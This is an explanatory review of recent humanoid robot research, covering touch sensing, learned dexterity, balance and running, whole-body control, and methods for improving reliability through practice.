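Speech software cuts sound into frames about 25 milliseconds long and splits each into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs, so later researchers knew that the processed signal still contained the words. Image software arranges pixels in a grid, and language models work on tokens. Brooks points out that no comparable technology can record what a fingertip feels and play it back to someone else, so nobody knows which measurements would be enough.

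Preparing the data helped in these three cases, but that doesn't show it is always necessary. Newer systems also rely on it less. Many image encoders no longer use convolutional layers, which Brooks gives as an example of borrowing from biology, though they still divide the picture into neighbouring patches.

His evidence for the importance of touch includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she drops matches, fumbles and takes about four times as long. She still lights one, but she can also still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. This test of one person on one task suggests that losing fingertip touch makes a hand slow and unreliable rather than useless. A robot without touch might have the same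 weakness.

Brooks names Figure and Tesla as companies that rely on video, but acknowledges that some university groups collect better data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand, so that the robot's fingers copy the wearer's and the wearer feels some of the resistance. Tacta Systems puts its touch sensors in a glove that factory workers wear on the job. Touch can therefore be recorded, but recordings remain scarce, and a policy can't easily combine readings from different sensors.

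Brooks concludes that expecting humanoids to do manual work as well as people within decades is "pure fantasy thinking". He expects more than ten years to pass before anyone profitably deploys a humanoid with even minimal dexterity. He discloses a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

### The Robot Olympics

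The quickest test of Brooks's argument came from Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him. In September 2025, Holson published a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of 15 everyday challenges, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. Brooks cited them as things any eight-year-old can do and robots cannot. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson expected them to take years, but that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

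*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.6, a successor to π0, on each of several manual tasks, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. The robot went through a self-closing door, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. It won gold in three events and silver in the other two.

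Holson had estimated from videos that such robots were precise to between one and three centimetres, and a key has to be lined up with its lock to within about a millimetre. The result is good evidence that policies without touch sensors can do more than coarse work, since π0's inputs include no touch or force and Physical Intelligence mentions no touch sensors in these tests. Holson had chosen the tasks, so the company couldn't select ones that suited its robot, although it did move some of them to a stationary robot.

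On average, the robot succeeded 52 percent of the time and completed 72 percent of the steps. Physical Intelligence says its policies were often inconsistent and that it didn't try everything that might have improved them. The trials show that a robot can do these tasks, but a 52 percent success rate is too low to count as dexterity.

The two gold tasks that the robot missed were beyond its hardware, so a better policy would not have helped. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so it couldn't turn the sleeve the right way out. It could peel an orange only with a metal tool, and the company doesn't count that because the rules required fingers. Slimmer fingers might have helped with both tasks.

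The trials are less informative about training on human video, the method Brooks criticised most, because π0.6 had trained on a large amount of data recorded from robots' own movements. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks without that robot training, the model never succeeded and completed only 9 percent of the steps. The robot data evidently supplied something that web images and text did not.

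### What video teaches fingers

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) put video to a stronger test in *PointWAM*, training a world action model on 1.15 million recordings of people using their hands, with no robot movements. Some recordings came with three-dimensional hand positions, and software reconstructed the positions for the others. The model represents the scene and the hands as points in space and predicts how the points will move. A second network, which learns from robot demonstrations, converts the predicted hand points into commands for a robot's fingers.

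After fine-tuning on simulated robot hands with 16 degrees of freedom each, the model averaged a 69.0 percent success rate on ten tasks, such as driving a nail with a hammer and folding a pair of glasses. Park and colleagues report that the human video accounted for 56.9 percentage points of this, which implies a success rate of about 12 percent without it. This strongly suggests that video can teach finger movements. The evidence is weaker in the EgoStudy experiments, where more video did not consistently improve predictions of fingertip positions.

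The 56.9-point difference overstates the advantage of human video over other training, because without the video, the network that predicts movements started from random values and learned only from the robot demonstrations. The best competing model, GR00T N1.6, averaged 57.3 percent, 11.7 points below PointWAM. On two physical tasks, with 24 trials each, PointWAM beat the other models by at most 25 points, or six trials, which could be due to chance. In simulation, it clicked a mouse in 97.3 percent of trials but completed a two-handed assembly in only 9.3 percent.

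DexArena shows a similar pattern over more tasks. Ping and colleagues trained six kinds of policy to control a simulated hand with 22 joints, using 100 demonstrations of each task. The policies received camera images and joint positions but no touch readings. GR00T N1.7 had the highest average success rate, at 61.4 percent. The table shows the best result from any of the six policies on some of the tasks, with 50 trials each.

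| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Open a fridge | 100 percent |
| Turn a nut already on its bolt | 100 percent |
| Unscrew a cap | 62 percent |
| Draw liquid into a pipette | 40 percent |
| Place a nut on a bolt | 34 percent |
| Type on a keyboard | 32 percent |
| Insert a plug | 16 percent |
| Pick up debris | 2 percent |

Turning a nut involves constant contact, but the thread guides the movement, so small errors hardly matter. When the robot places the nut on the bolt, nothing guides it until the two parts line up. The images may also be too coarse for this work. They were 256 pixels wide, so if a camera covered half a metre of table, each pixel would cover about two millimetres. Ping and colleagues didn't test a version with touch, so their results don't establish how much touch would have improved the low scores.

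Joining the short tasks together was harder still. ACT, an imitation-learning method, opened a lunch box in 100 percent of trials, placed the bread in 88 percent and scooped the tomato in 44 percent. If these rates carried over to the full meal, it would succeed about 39 percent of the time, but it failed all 50 attempts. Each step began wherever the previous one had left the hands and objects, rather than from the tidy starting positions used in training. Across all ten long tasks, ACT succeeded in 1.2 percent of trials on average. Four other methods never completed a long task, and neither did π0.5 in the four tasks where Ping and colleagues have verified its results.

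### Measured and predicted touch

Fan and Guo (2026), in *PredTac*, compared policies with and without touch on a physical robot. The three tasks were plugging in a USB connector, pulling out a barbed part and rotating a valve. A policy using only vision averaged 21.1 percent, compared with 72.2 percent when it also used touch sensors. This supports Brooks's view that touch matters.

Fan and Guo also tested a version that complicates that conclusion. They trained a network to estimate the touch readings from the images and the robot's own state, then gave the policy these estimates instead of measurements. The policy averaged 70.0 percent, and the difference of about two points from the result with measured touch is too small to mean much. The robot's state probably contains more information about contact than it seems to, because if a motor pushes toward a target angle and the joint stops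 short, something must be in the way.

The estimates depended on real touch sensors during training, so the method reduces the need for sensors on working robots but still requires touch data. It is also unlikely to solve the wet glass problem, because the image and joint angles would be the same for a wet glass and a dry one until the wet one began to slide.

### Touch dreaming

Adding touch sensors doesn't always improve a robot's performance. For *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026), Niu, Fang and colleagues built a humanoid whose hands each give 1,062 touch readings from 17 regions of the fingers and palm. They found that a standard policy did better with these readings on some tasks and worse on others.

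Their solution is to make the policy predict what its hands will feel. During training, it outputs an action chunk together with the forces in its hand joints and the touch readings over the same period. The quantity that training minimises has three parts:

loss = action error + *a* × force error + *b* × touch error

The constants *a* and *b* weight the predictions. A policy trained only on actions can ignore touch whenever the images are enough to copy the operator. The extra terms prevent this, because predicting the next contact requires the network to represent the current one.

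Raw touch readings make a poor target, since most are near zero at any moment and the rest are noisy. An encoder therefore compresses them into a short list of numbers, and the policy predicts that list. This creates a risk that the encoder will give every touch the same code, which would make prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, the targets come from a second copy of the encoder that changes slowly:

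new copy = α × old copy + (1 − α) × current encoder

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the copy follows. When the robot is working, it uses only the actions and ignores the predicted touch, so the method adds no delay.

Niu and colleagues tested the robot on five tasks, with 40 minutes to an hour of demonstrations for each:

- inserting a T-shaped block into a base with 3.5 millimetres of clearance;
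- pushing a book until it overhung an edge, then gripping it and putting it on a shelf;
- folding a towel;
- squatting to pick up a scoop and clearing a litter box;
- carrying two cups of tea from a bar to a table.

Each method had 20 trials on each of five tasks. Touch dreaming raised the average success rate by 30.0 percentage points over the better of two standard policies on each task. The relative gain was 90.9 percent, which implies a rise from about 33 to 63 percent. With 100 trials per method, this gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

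The new policy also had a different architecture, so touch doesn't account for the whole gain. In the tea-carrying task, the standard policies often picked up both cups but then failed to turn and walk properly. Niu and colleagues attribute the new policy's improvement on this task mainly to its separate outputs for walking commands.

To isolate the effect of touch, they removed parts of their system and tested it on the block and the towel. Adding touch readings without predicting them slightly lowered the average success rate. Predicting compressed readings raised the success rate by 30 percent, in relative terms, compared with predicting raw ones. With 20 trials per task, some of that difference may be luck, but the result fits Brooks's claim that learning depends on putting the data into a suitable form. Here, though, a network learned most of that form from about an hour of recordings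 per task, using far fewer sensors than a human hand has.

The results also bear on his claim that robots learn reactions where people follow plans. An action chunk is already a short plan, and this policy also learns to predict what carrying it out should feel like. But the robot doesn't use those predictions while it works, so it can't detect when a contact feels different from what was predicted. A person tightening a screw makes that comparison constantly. GR00T 2 can't make it because it has no touch input.

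## Walking, running and using the whole body

Standard policies in the touch-dreaming study struggled to walk while carrying tea, but robots are much better at walking and running without a load. In April 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon faster than any person has. Robots usually learn to balance through reinforcement learning in simulation, whereas most policies for hands learn from demonstrations.

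### Learning to balance

An upright robot is unstable, so a small lean grows quickly. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, an uncorrected lean of one degree grows to about four degrees in 0.65 seconds and 14 degrees in one second. π0 can take 0.65 seconds to begin responding to a change, so developers use a smaller, faster policy for balance. This policy takes in the joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, and its own recent commands, and it outputs target angles that the control loop in each joint follows.

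Training takes place on thousands of simulated robots at once, and each earns a reward at every time step. A simple reward for walking is

reward = exp(−4 × (*v* − *u*)²) − *a* × tilt² − *b* × torque² − *c* × (change in command)²

Here *v* is the robot's forward speed in metres per second and *u* is the speed it should reach. The first term is 1 when the two match and shrinks toward zero as the gap between them grows. If *u* is 1, a robot walking at 0.9 earns 0.96 and one standing still earns 0.02. The tilt term penalizes leaning. The torque term penalizes effort, which drains the battery and heats the motors, and the last term penalizes jerky movement.

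A fall ends the attempt, so the robot loses all the reward it could have earned later. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* have to be small, because if the penalties outweighed the first term, the policy would score best by falling at once.

As usual in sim-to-real training, developers vary friction and mass from one simulated robot to the next. They also shove the robots at random moments. If the range of conditions is wide enough, the physical robot behaves like another of the simulated ones. But a policy that can't distinguish ice from rubber may take short, careful steps on both.

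One remedy is to train two policies. The teacher receives privileged information, which means quantities that only the simulator knows exactly, such as the friction of the floor and the robot's true speed. It can learn short steps for ice and long ones for rubber. The student receives only what a physical robot's sensors would measure, over a short stretch of recent time, and learns to copy the teacher:

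loss = average of ‖ student(recent sensor readings) − teacher(sensor readings, privileged information) ‖²

The student can succeed because the recent readings contain clues to the hidden quantities. If a foot slid further than the last command should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery. Training includes situations that the student's own commands lead to, so the student also learns to recover from its own errors. After training, only the student runs on the robot.

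### Copying recorded human movement

A reward for walking does little to help a robot learn to crawl or get up from the floor, so each new skill would need its own reward formula. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) replaced these formulas with the single task of copying recordings of people moving. The simulated robot gets a higher reward the more closely its body parts match the recorded positions and speeds, with penalties for rough movement. Each recording gives a target every fiftieth of a second, so the policy gets detailed feedback throughout.

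To train SONIC, the Nvidia team started with about 700 hours of motion capture, converted it to the proportions of the Unitree G1 humanoid and removed movements the robot could not perform. Training on the remaining 611 hours took a week on 128 graphics chips. SONIC does not use a separate teacher policy. During training, a second network receives the simulator's exact values and estimates future reward, which helps the algorithm evaluate each command. The policy receives only noisy sensor readings and the movement it should copy.

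In simulation, the largest version followed 99.6 percent of movements of kinds it had not been trained on, while a version about one-thirtieth the size followed 98.0 percent, so the largest version failed one fifth as often. On a physical G1 robot, the policy completed 123 of 124 movements on the first attempt (95 percent interval, about 96 to 99.9 percent).

The test was fairly lenient. A movement failed only if the pelvis, a hand or a foot was more than 25 centimetres higher or lower than in the recording, and the robot did not have to end up in the same part of the room as the person. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may lose its balance in very fast movements. Even so, one policy can now perform many kinds of movement that would once have needed separate controllers.

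### Why legs came before hands

A simulator for walking mainly has to model the robot, whose body is the same in every trial and whose manufacturer knows the length and weight of every part. On a hard floor, the surroundings affect the robot mostly through the soles of its feet. A simulator for kitchen work also has to model sponges, wet plates and ripe tomatoes, each with its own shape, stiffness and friction. Small errors in modeling contact with these objects matter a great deal, as the DexArena replays showed.

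Walking also tolerates the errors that remain, which would be too large for a task such as putting a key in a lock. SONIC's feet were off target by an average of 29 millimetres in simulation and 54 millimetres on the physical robot, yet the robot nearly always stayed upright, because the next step can make up for a bad one.

Walking is easy to score in simulation because the simulator already calculates the robot's speed and tilt and whether it has fallen. A robot can also cross a flat floor without cameras, so the developer doesn't need realistic simulated images.

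How well learned control works therefore depends mainly on whether the task is easy to simulate and score. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand could learn in simulation because it handled one known object with a clear goal. Leg movements become harder to simulate and score when the surroundings matter. The movements that Luo and colleagues removed included climbing stairs and sitting down, which require more than a flat floor.

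### The half-marathon

The Beijing E-Town half-marathon for humanoids gives the clearest comparison with human runners. The smartphone maker Honor built the 2026 winner, which Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* calls the D1. The robot averaged about 25 kilometres an hour.

| Runner | Time | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest robot, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | guided by operators |
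| Honor D1, April 2026 | 50:26 | autonomous |
| Another Honor robot, April 2026 | 48:19 | remote |
| Yomif Kejelcha, August 2026 | 56:51 | human |

Reports of the race compared the D1 with the human record at the time, 57:20. Kejelcha has since lowered it to 56:51, according to World Athletics' *Kejelcha regains world half marathon record with 56:51 in Buenos Aires* (2026), and Serrano's *Kejelcha recupera el récord mundial de medio maratón oficial* (2026) reports that the time is now official. The D1 is still faster by 6 minutes and 25 seconds, or about 11 percent.

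Remote help mattered less to this result than to the previous year's. In 2025, operators had to guide the robots throughout the race, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). In 2026, the organisers added 20 percent to the times of remote-controlled robots. This raised one robot's time from 48:19 to about 57:59, so the D1 won. Still, only about 40 percent of the robots ran autonomously, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record*.

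Battery changes also make it harder to compare robots' race times with people's. A robot that stops for a fresh battery recovers in a way no person can, and its finishing time alone doesn't show whether it stopped. At lower speeds, a single charge can last a long way. Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* describes a four-legged robot that covered a full marathon on one charge in 4:19:52, but it averaged less than 10 kilometres an hour, and four legs make balance easier.

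The course tests speed and endurance on a road, not on stairs, loose gravel or a cluttered floor. It also rewards a body that does nothing else. The D1 has simple blade-like limbs and a liquid cooling system for its joint motors. Live Science gives a top speed of 4 kilometres an hour for a different Honor humanoid, which has five-fingered hands and is meant to help with shopping and inspections. (The article also identifies this robot as the remote-controlled runner, but at that speed the race would have taken more than five hours.)

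The robots' reliability has probably improved less than their best time. Six of the 21 robots in the 2025 race finished, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. More than 100 teams entered in 2026, and Mint reports that one robot fell at the line and another hit a barrier. The best machine in a large field set the record, so it is fair to compare it with a human record, but it is a poor guide to how an ordinary humanoid would do.

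### Table tennis

Table tennis tests fast reactions rather than endurance. Sony AI trained Ace, a robot arm with eight joints, by reinforcement learning. According to Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露*, in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had competed for at least ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, but lost both matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals.

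Ace has since improved. In December 2025 it beat one of the two professionals it played. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world. The April 2025 results appeared in *Nature*, but Sony AI reported the later ones itself.

Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, played on a standard table under competition rules, with professional umpires, whereas researchers in many earlier experiments had changed the rules to suit their robots. Sony also tried to keep the arm's speed and reach comparable to a skilled player's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026). Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says it would be easy to build a machine that won just by hitting the ball too fast to return.

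The main advantage Ace kept was its vision. Nine cameras around the court track the ball, and the system measures its spin by following the printed logo. A human player has to judge spin with two eyes from one end of the table. Ace also has no legs, so it doesn't have to balance while it swings.

Ace's success fits the explanation for why learned control worked for legs before it worked for hands. A table-tennis ball has a standard size and weight and bounces predictably, and every rally produces a clear score. Ace has surpassed many skilled people at a task that requires fast, precise contact, but it handles only one familiar object in a setting that never changes.

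Humanoids that have to stay upright are less advanced at racket sports. In August 2026, twelve teams entered the first table-tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games, where the robots played only one another. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that they used ten cameras around the table instead of onboard cameras. In a tennis exhibition at the same games, a humanoid exchanged shots with former champion Zheng Jie, then fell on its back after a high, looping ball and got up within seconds, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026).

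### Moving and handling objects together

A robot that can walk and pick up a pan may still be unable to carry the pan across a kitchen, because walking and holding the pan disturb each other. A 35-kilogram robot holding a 2-kilogram pan 60 centimetres in front of it has to shift its body back by about 3.4 centimetres to keep the combined centre of mass over its feet. That shift moves the hands, and so does every step.

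Engineers traditionally avoided the problem by using separate controllers for walking and handling objects, one after the other. The robot walked, stopped, steadied itself, reached, grasped and walked on. This is slow, and it fails when a job requires both at once, such as holding a door open while stepping through it.

Figure's humanoid model from January 2026 controls the whole body together. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers:

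- System 2, the slow planner, sets a goal such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it.
- System 1 turns that goal, the camera images, the fingertip touch readings and the joint positions into targets for every joint, 200 times a second.
- System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it follows those targets, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second.

System 0 is a small network with 10 million parameters. Like SONIC, it learned by copying human movement in simulation. Its training used more than 1,000 hours of recordings and more than 200,000 simulated robots in parallel. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

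In the main demonstration, the robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away in cabinets, then reloaded the machine and started it. The run took four minutes and 61 actions. With its hands full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure says that nobody steered it or intervened.

If so, one policy can coordinate the legs, arms and fingers through a long job, an advance on robots that replay planned movements. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that it is unclear how the robot would manage in a different kitchen. Figure also showed Helix 02 picking out a single pill and pushing 5 millilitres from a syringe, again without giving success rates. Its successor, Helix 2.5, has a published success rate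 of 56 percent in unfamiliar homes, but for different chores.

Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to GR00T N1.5, an earlier Nvidia VLA. An encoder compresses each stretch of movement into a short code, and the VLA outputs this code and the finger positions. SONIC then turns the code into commands for the whole body. After fine-tuning on 200 to 3,900 demonstrations, the G1 had an average success rate of 75 percent on five tasks.

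The hardest task was to pick up a drink can, walk to a bin, open the lid by pressing a pedal with one foot, and throw the can in. The robot succeeded in six of ten trials. When the VLA described each body pose explicitly instead of using the code, the robot never succeeded. The 95 percent interval for the success rate of six in ten is wide, from 31 to 83 percent, but the difference between six successes and none is unlikely to be luck, so the form in which the VLA passes on its plan evidently matters.

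### Predicting the robot's own body

A layered design works best if the lower layer accurately carries out the upper layer's commands. Nvidia's description of GR00T N1.6 says that training in simulation lets the vision-language-action model (VLA) "assume reliable whole-body control" and focus on the task. In *HWAM*, Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by measuring how closely joints followed commands. The joints of a humanoid made by their company, LimX Dynamics, were an average of 4.4 degrees from the commanded angles, compared with 0.65 degrees for a pair of stationary arms.

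If the shoulder angle is off by 4.4 degrees, a hand 60 centimetres from the shoulder will be about 4.6 centimetres out of place, enough to miss a cup handle. The two robots had little in common, so some of the difference may come from the motors or the tasks rather than from balance. But the balance controller must sometimes depart from its targets, because following them exactly could make the robot fall.

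HWAM is a world action model that predicts the robot's body as well as its surroundings. It outputs each command together with the joint angles that will probably result. The robot carries out only the commands, but learning to predict the angles makes the model more likely to account for the controller's corrections.

HWAM picked up the right sweet and put it in the right part of a tray in 84 of 119 trials (71 percent), compared with 75 of 120 (62.5 percent) for π0.5, a gap that chance could explain. On the one task that involved moving around, picking up a soft toy, HWAM succeeded 73 percent of the time and π0.5 61 percent. Predicting the body raised success on the toy task from 55 to 73 percent with the training method that HWAM uses, but lowered it from 60 to 45.5 percent with a simpler method. Yang and colleagues give trial counts only for the sweets, so it is hard to tell how much of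 the differences on the toy task is due to chance.

In *ζ0*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) add a similar prediction to existing VLAs on the G1, with SONIC as the balance controller. Their model predicts the camera view and the angles of 29 joints over the next 0.6 seconds. They train it with privileged information, an idea borrowed from work on legged robots. A teacher sees the recording of what happened next, and the model learns to make predictions that lead to the same movements as the real future would.

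The predicted joint angles were off by about 4.5 degrees at the end of the 0.6 seconds, half the error of assuming the robot would stay still. Over 420 simulated trials, adding the predictions to GR00T N1.7 raised its average success rate from 70.5 to 79.5 percent. Without the body predictions, the rate was 73.1 percent. The losses were largest on tasks such as moving a box and kicking a football, where a camera on the robot's head often can't show how the body responds to contact.

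On six physical tasks, including clearing a table and drying a person's hair, the success rate rose from 75 percent (45 of 60 trials) to 85 percent (51 of 60). The difference could be due to chance.

GR00T N1.7 reached 75 percent without the new predictions, whereas in RoboColosseum the same VLA completed none of the tasks on the same model of humanoid. Chen and colleagues chose their own tasks and used SONIC as the low-level controller. The difference could come from better balance control, easier tasks or both, and no trial has yet separated the two effects.

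## Reliability and speed over long tasks

Figure showed one run in which Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, completing all 61 actions. That shows the robot is capable of the job. Reliability means doing it nearly every time over thousands of attempts, and a household that runs its dishwasher daily would reach a thousand in less than three years. According to Physical Intelligence's post on learning from practice, *π*0.6* (2025), it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time using demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time.

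### How failures add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the robot completes each one with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the whole task. Then

chance of completing the task = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes a 61-step task 54 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it completes the task 94 percent of the time. To complete the task 99 percent of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 6,000. Confirming that failure rate for a single step, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 18,000 trials without a failure.

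The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot never recovers from a mistake. Real failures often cluster in the same runs. If a robot failed at every step in one run out of 100 and at none in the other 99, its success rate would be 99 percent both per step and on the whole task. Dependence can also push the success rate below what the formula predicts, because a step that ends slightly wrong makes the next one harder. That happened in the DexArena lunch-box test, where multiplying the success rates of the separate steps predicted 39 percent success, but the policy failed all 50 attempts.

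Recovery can help a great deal. If the robot notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, the success rate per step becomes

effective *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)

A robot that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective success rate of 99.9 percent per step, so it completes the 61-step task 94 percent of the time instead of 54 percent. To complete the task 99 percent of the time, it would have to repair all but about one in 60 of its mistakes. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be repaired, so tasks with fragile objects limit the share of mistakes a robot can repair. Robots can already do well on long tasks where mistakes are rare or repairable. For example, GR00T 2, with a reasoning model as its planner, completed 97 to 98 percent of toy assemblies.

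### Why imitation drifts

A policy can repair a mistake only if it has learned what to do after one, but demonstrations by skilled operators contain few of the mistakes a robot makes. Small errors therefore lead the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

Recovering from mistakes matters more in longer tasks. Let ε be the chance of a wrong movement at any moment that resembles the demonstrations. Over *n* moments, a policy that always gets back on track at once makes about ε × *n* wrong movements on average. In the worst case, the policy never gets back, so one mistake spoils every later movement and the average is about ε × *n*²/2. A one-minute task at 50 movements a second has 3,000 moments. If ε is one in 100,000, the policy that recovers makes 0.03 wrong movements on average, and the one that never recovers makes 45. Doubling the length of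 the task doubles the first average but quadruples the second.

Real policies fall between these cases. More demonstrations of perfect work lower ε but do little to teach recovery. Physical Intelligence argues that imitation has worked better for language models because many of them produce a fixed output, whereas each movement a robot makes changes the situation it must handle next.

Recordings of the robot's own attempts do contain its mistakes, but a policy trained to copy them would learn to repeat those mistakes. The developer needs some way to indicate during training which recorded movements were good.

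### Recap and the value of each movement

Physical Intelligence used a method called Recap to improve a VLA through practice (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover. The developers then retrain the model on all the data collected so far, and can repeat the cycle.

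A score given at the end of an attempt doesn't identify which movement caused the outcome. If a robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, it may not fail until much later, when it tries to lock the basket into place. Working out which movement caused the outcome is called credit assignment.

Recap does this with a value function, a second network that uses the camera images and the command to estimate how well the attempt is going. Each time step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt incurs a large extra penalty. If success is certain, a value of −1,000 means that 1,000 steps remain, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. The values are given in steps here for clarity, but Amin and colleagues rescale them to lie between −1 and 0.

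The advantage of a movement is how much better or worse things went over the next second than the value function expected:

advantage = *V*(one second later) − *V*(now) − 50

Here *V* is the value, and the 50 accounts for the steps that have passed. Suppose the value is −1,000 when the robot reaches for the portafilter. If it is −920 a second later, the advantage is −920 + 1,000 − 50 = 30, so the robot has saved 30 steps. If the robot instead grips at a bad angle and the value drops to −1,200, the advantage is −250. The bad grip gets a low score immediately, even if the failure comes 20 seconds later.

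The software then adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input for each recorded movement. It usually sets the threshold so that about 40 percent of the practice movements count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, only about 10 percent do. Corrections by a human operator always count as positive, on the assumption that the operator knew what to do. The model trains on both good and bad movements and learns how they differ. When the robot is working, the software always adds "Advantage: positive" to the input. The later π0.7 uses its quality labels in much the same way.

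### What practice changed

Amin and colleagues measured both success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour). Every task had a time limit.

| Task | Time limit | Success rate after practice | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | over 90 percent | up by half over two rounds |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | below 90 percent | more than doubled |
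| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | over 90 percent | more than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | about 90 percent for folding and labelling | doubled after two rounds |

Practice also cut the failure rate on the espresso and button-up shirt tasks by about half, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. A final success rate of 90 percent would imply about 80 percent before practice. The company claims in its post that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, which can't be right if the final rate was above 90 percent and the failures only halved.

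The amount of practice was modest. For the T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts per round, with no human corrections. For the boxes, each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round, then doubled. Amin and colleagues also trained two established reinforcement learning methods, PPO and AWR, on the same shirt-folding data, and both produced far lower throughput than Recap.

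Practice can also correct a specific recurring mistake. The fine-tuned model often folded one orange T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the team started every attempt with the shirt laid out in a way that tended to cause this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot folded the shirt properly 97 percent of the time, though the test covered only one shirt in one starting position.

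The team let the robots run for long periods. One folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. An espresso robot ran for 13 hours according to the paper, or from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. (18 hours) according to the post. These runs show that the robots could keep going after minor mistakes, but not that every drink was good. At a 90 percent success rate, a café that sold 200 drinks a day would have about 20 failures.

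Some of these failures would be timeouts rather than spills. In box assembly, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so a longer time limit would have raised the success rate without any change to the robot. The success rate here therefore partly measures speed, and a published rate means little without the time limit.

Recap still depends on people to mark the attempts, reset the scene and step in with corrections. The robot also explores very little. It finds better movements mainly through random variation in what it already does, so practice works best when the model starts out reasonably good at the task.

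### Online practice with an RL token

Recap retrains a model with billions of parameters after each batch of attempts, which is a slow way to fix one difficult moment, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the large model unchanged and trains two small networks by online reinforcement learning, in which training continues while the robot practises rather than between batches.

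The small networks need a compact description of the scene. For each set of images, the VLA computes a long series of vectors. An added encoder compresses these into a single vector, the RL token, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the originals from it. Reconstruction fails if the token leaves out too much, so training forces the encoder to keep most of the information in the vectors.

One small network, the critic, estimates how much future reward an action chunk will bring. The other, the actor, receives the chunk that the VLA proposes and edits it. Training the actor minimises

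loss = −*Q*(*x*, *a*) + β × ‖ *a* − *ã* ‖²

Here *x* is the RL token together with the robot's position, *Q* is the critic's estimate, *a* is the edited chunk and *ã* is the VLA's proposal. The first term rewards edits that the critic rates as likely to succeed. The second penalises edits that stray far from the proposal, with strength set by the constant β. Early in training, the actor could score well by copying the proposal, so the software hides the proposal in some of the training examples. The MiDAS method also trains a small network to edit the chunks of a frozen model.

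Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.6 on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task, then let the robot practise the hardest few seconds of each. The tasks were driving a 3-millimetre screw, threading a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Practice produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 percent, and the robot plugged in the cable and the charger about three times as fast as before.

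With practice, a robot became faster than its human operators at inserting an Ethernet cable. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives a median of 228 time steps for the original model, 146 for the operators and 66 for the model after practice, or about 4.6, 2.9 and 1.3 seconds at 50 steps a second. The original model often approached the socket, backed off and tried again. After practice, the robot pushed the plug in with one smooth movement and wiggled it if it caught, which no operator had demonstrated. Imitation alone is unlikely to have produced this speed, because a policy trained to copy operators isn't trained to be faster than they are. But the operators were controlling the robot's arms, so the result doesn't show that the robot is faster than a person plugging in a cable by hand.

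Removing the penalty for departing from the VLA's proposal reduced performance more than any other change tested. Replacing the RL token with the output of an ordinary image encoder halved the throughput. When the actor chose one movement at a time instead of a chunk of ten, it could not reliably match the original model, because information about the final success had to pass back through hundreds of decisions.

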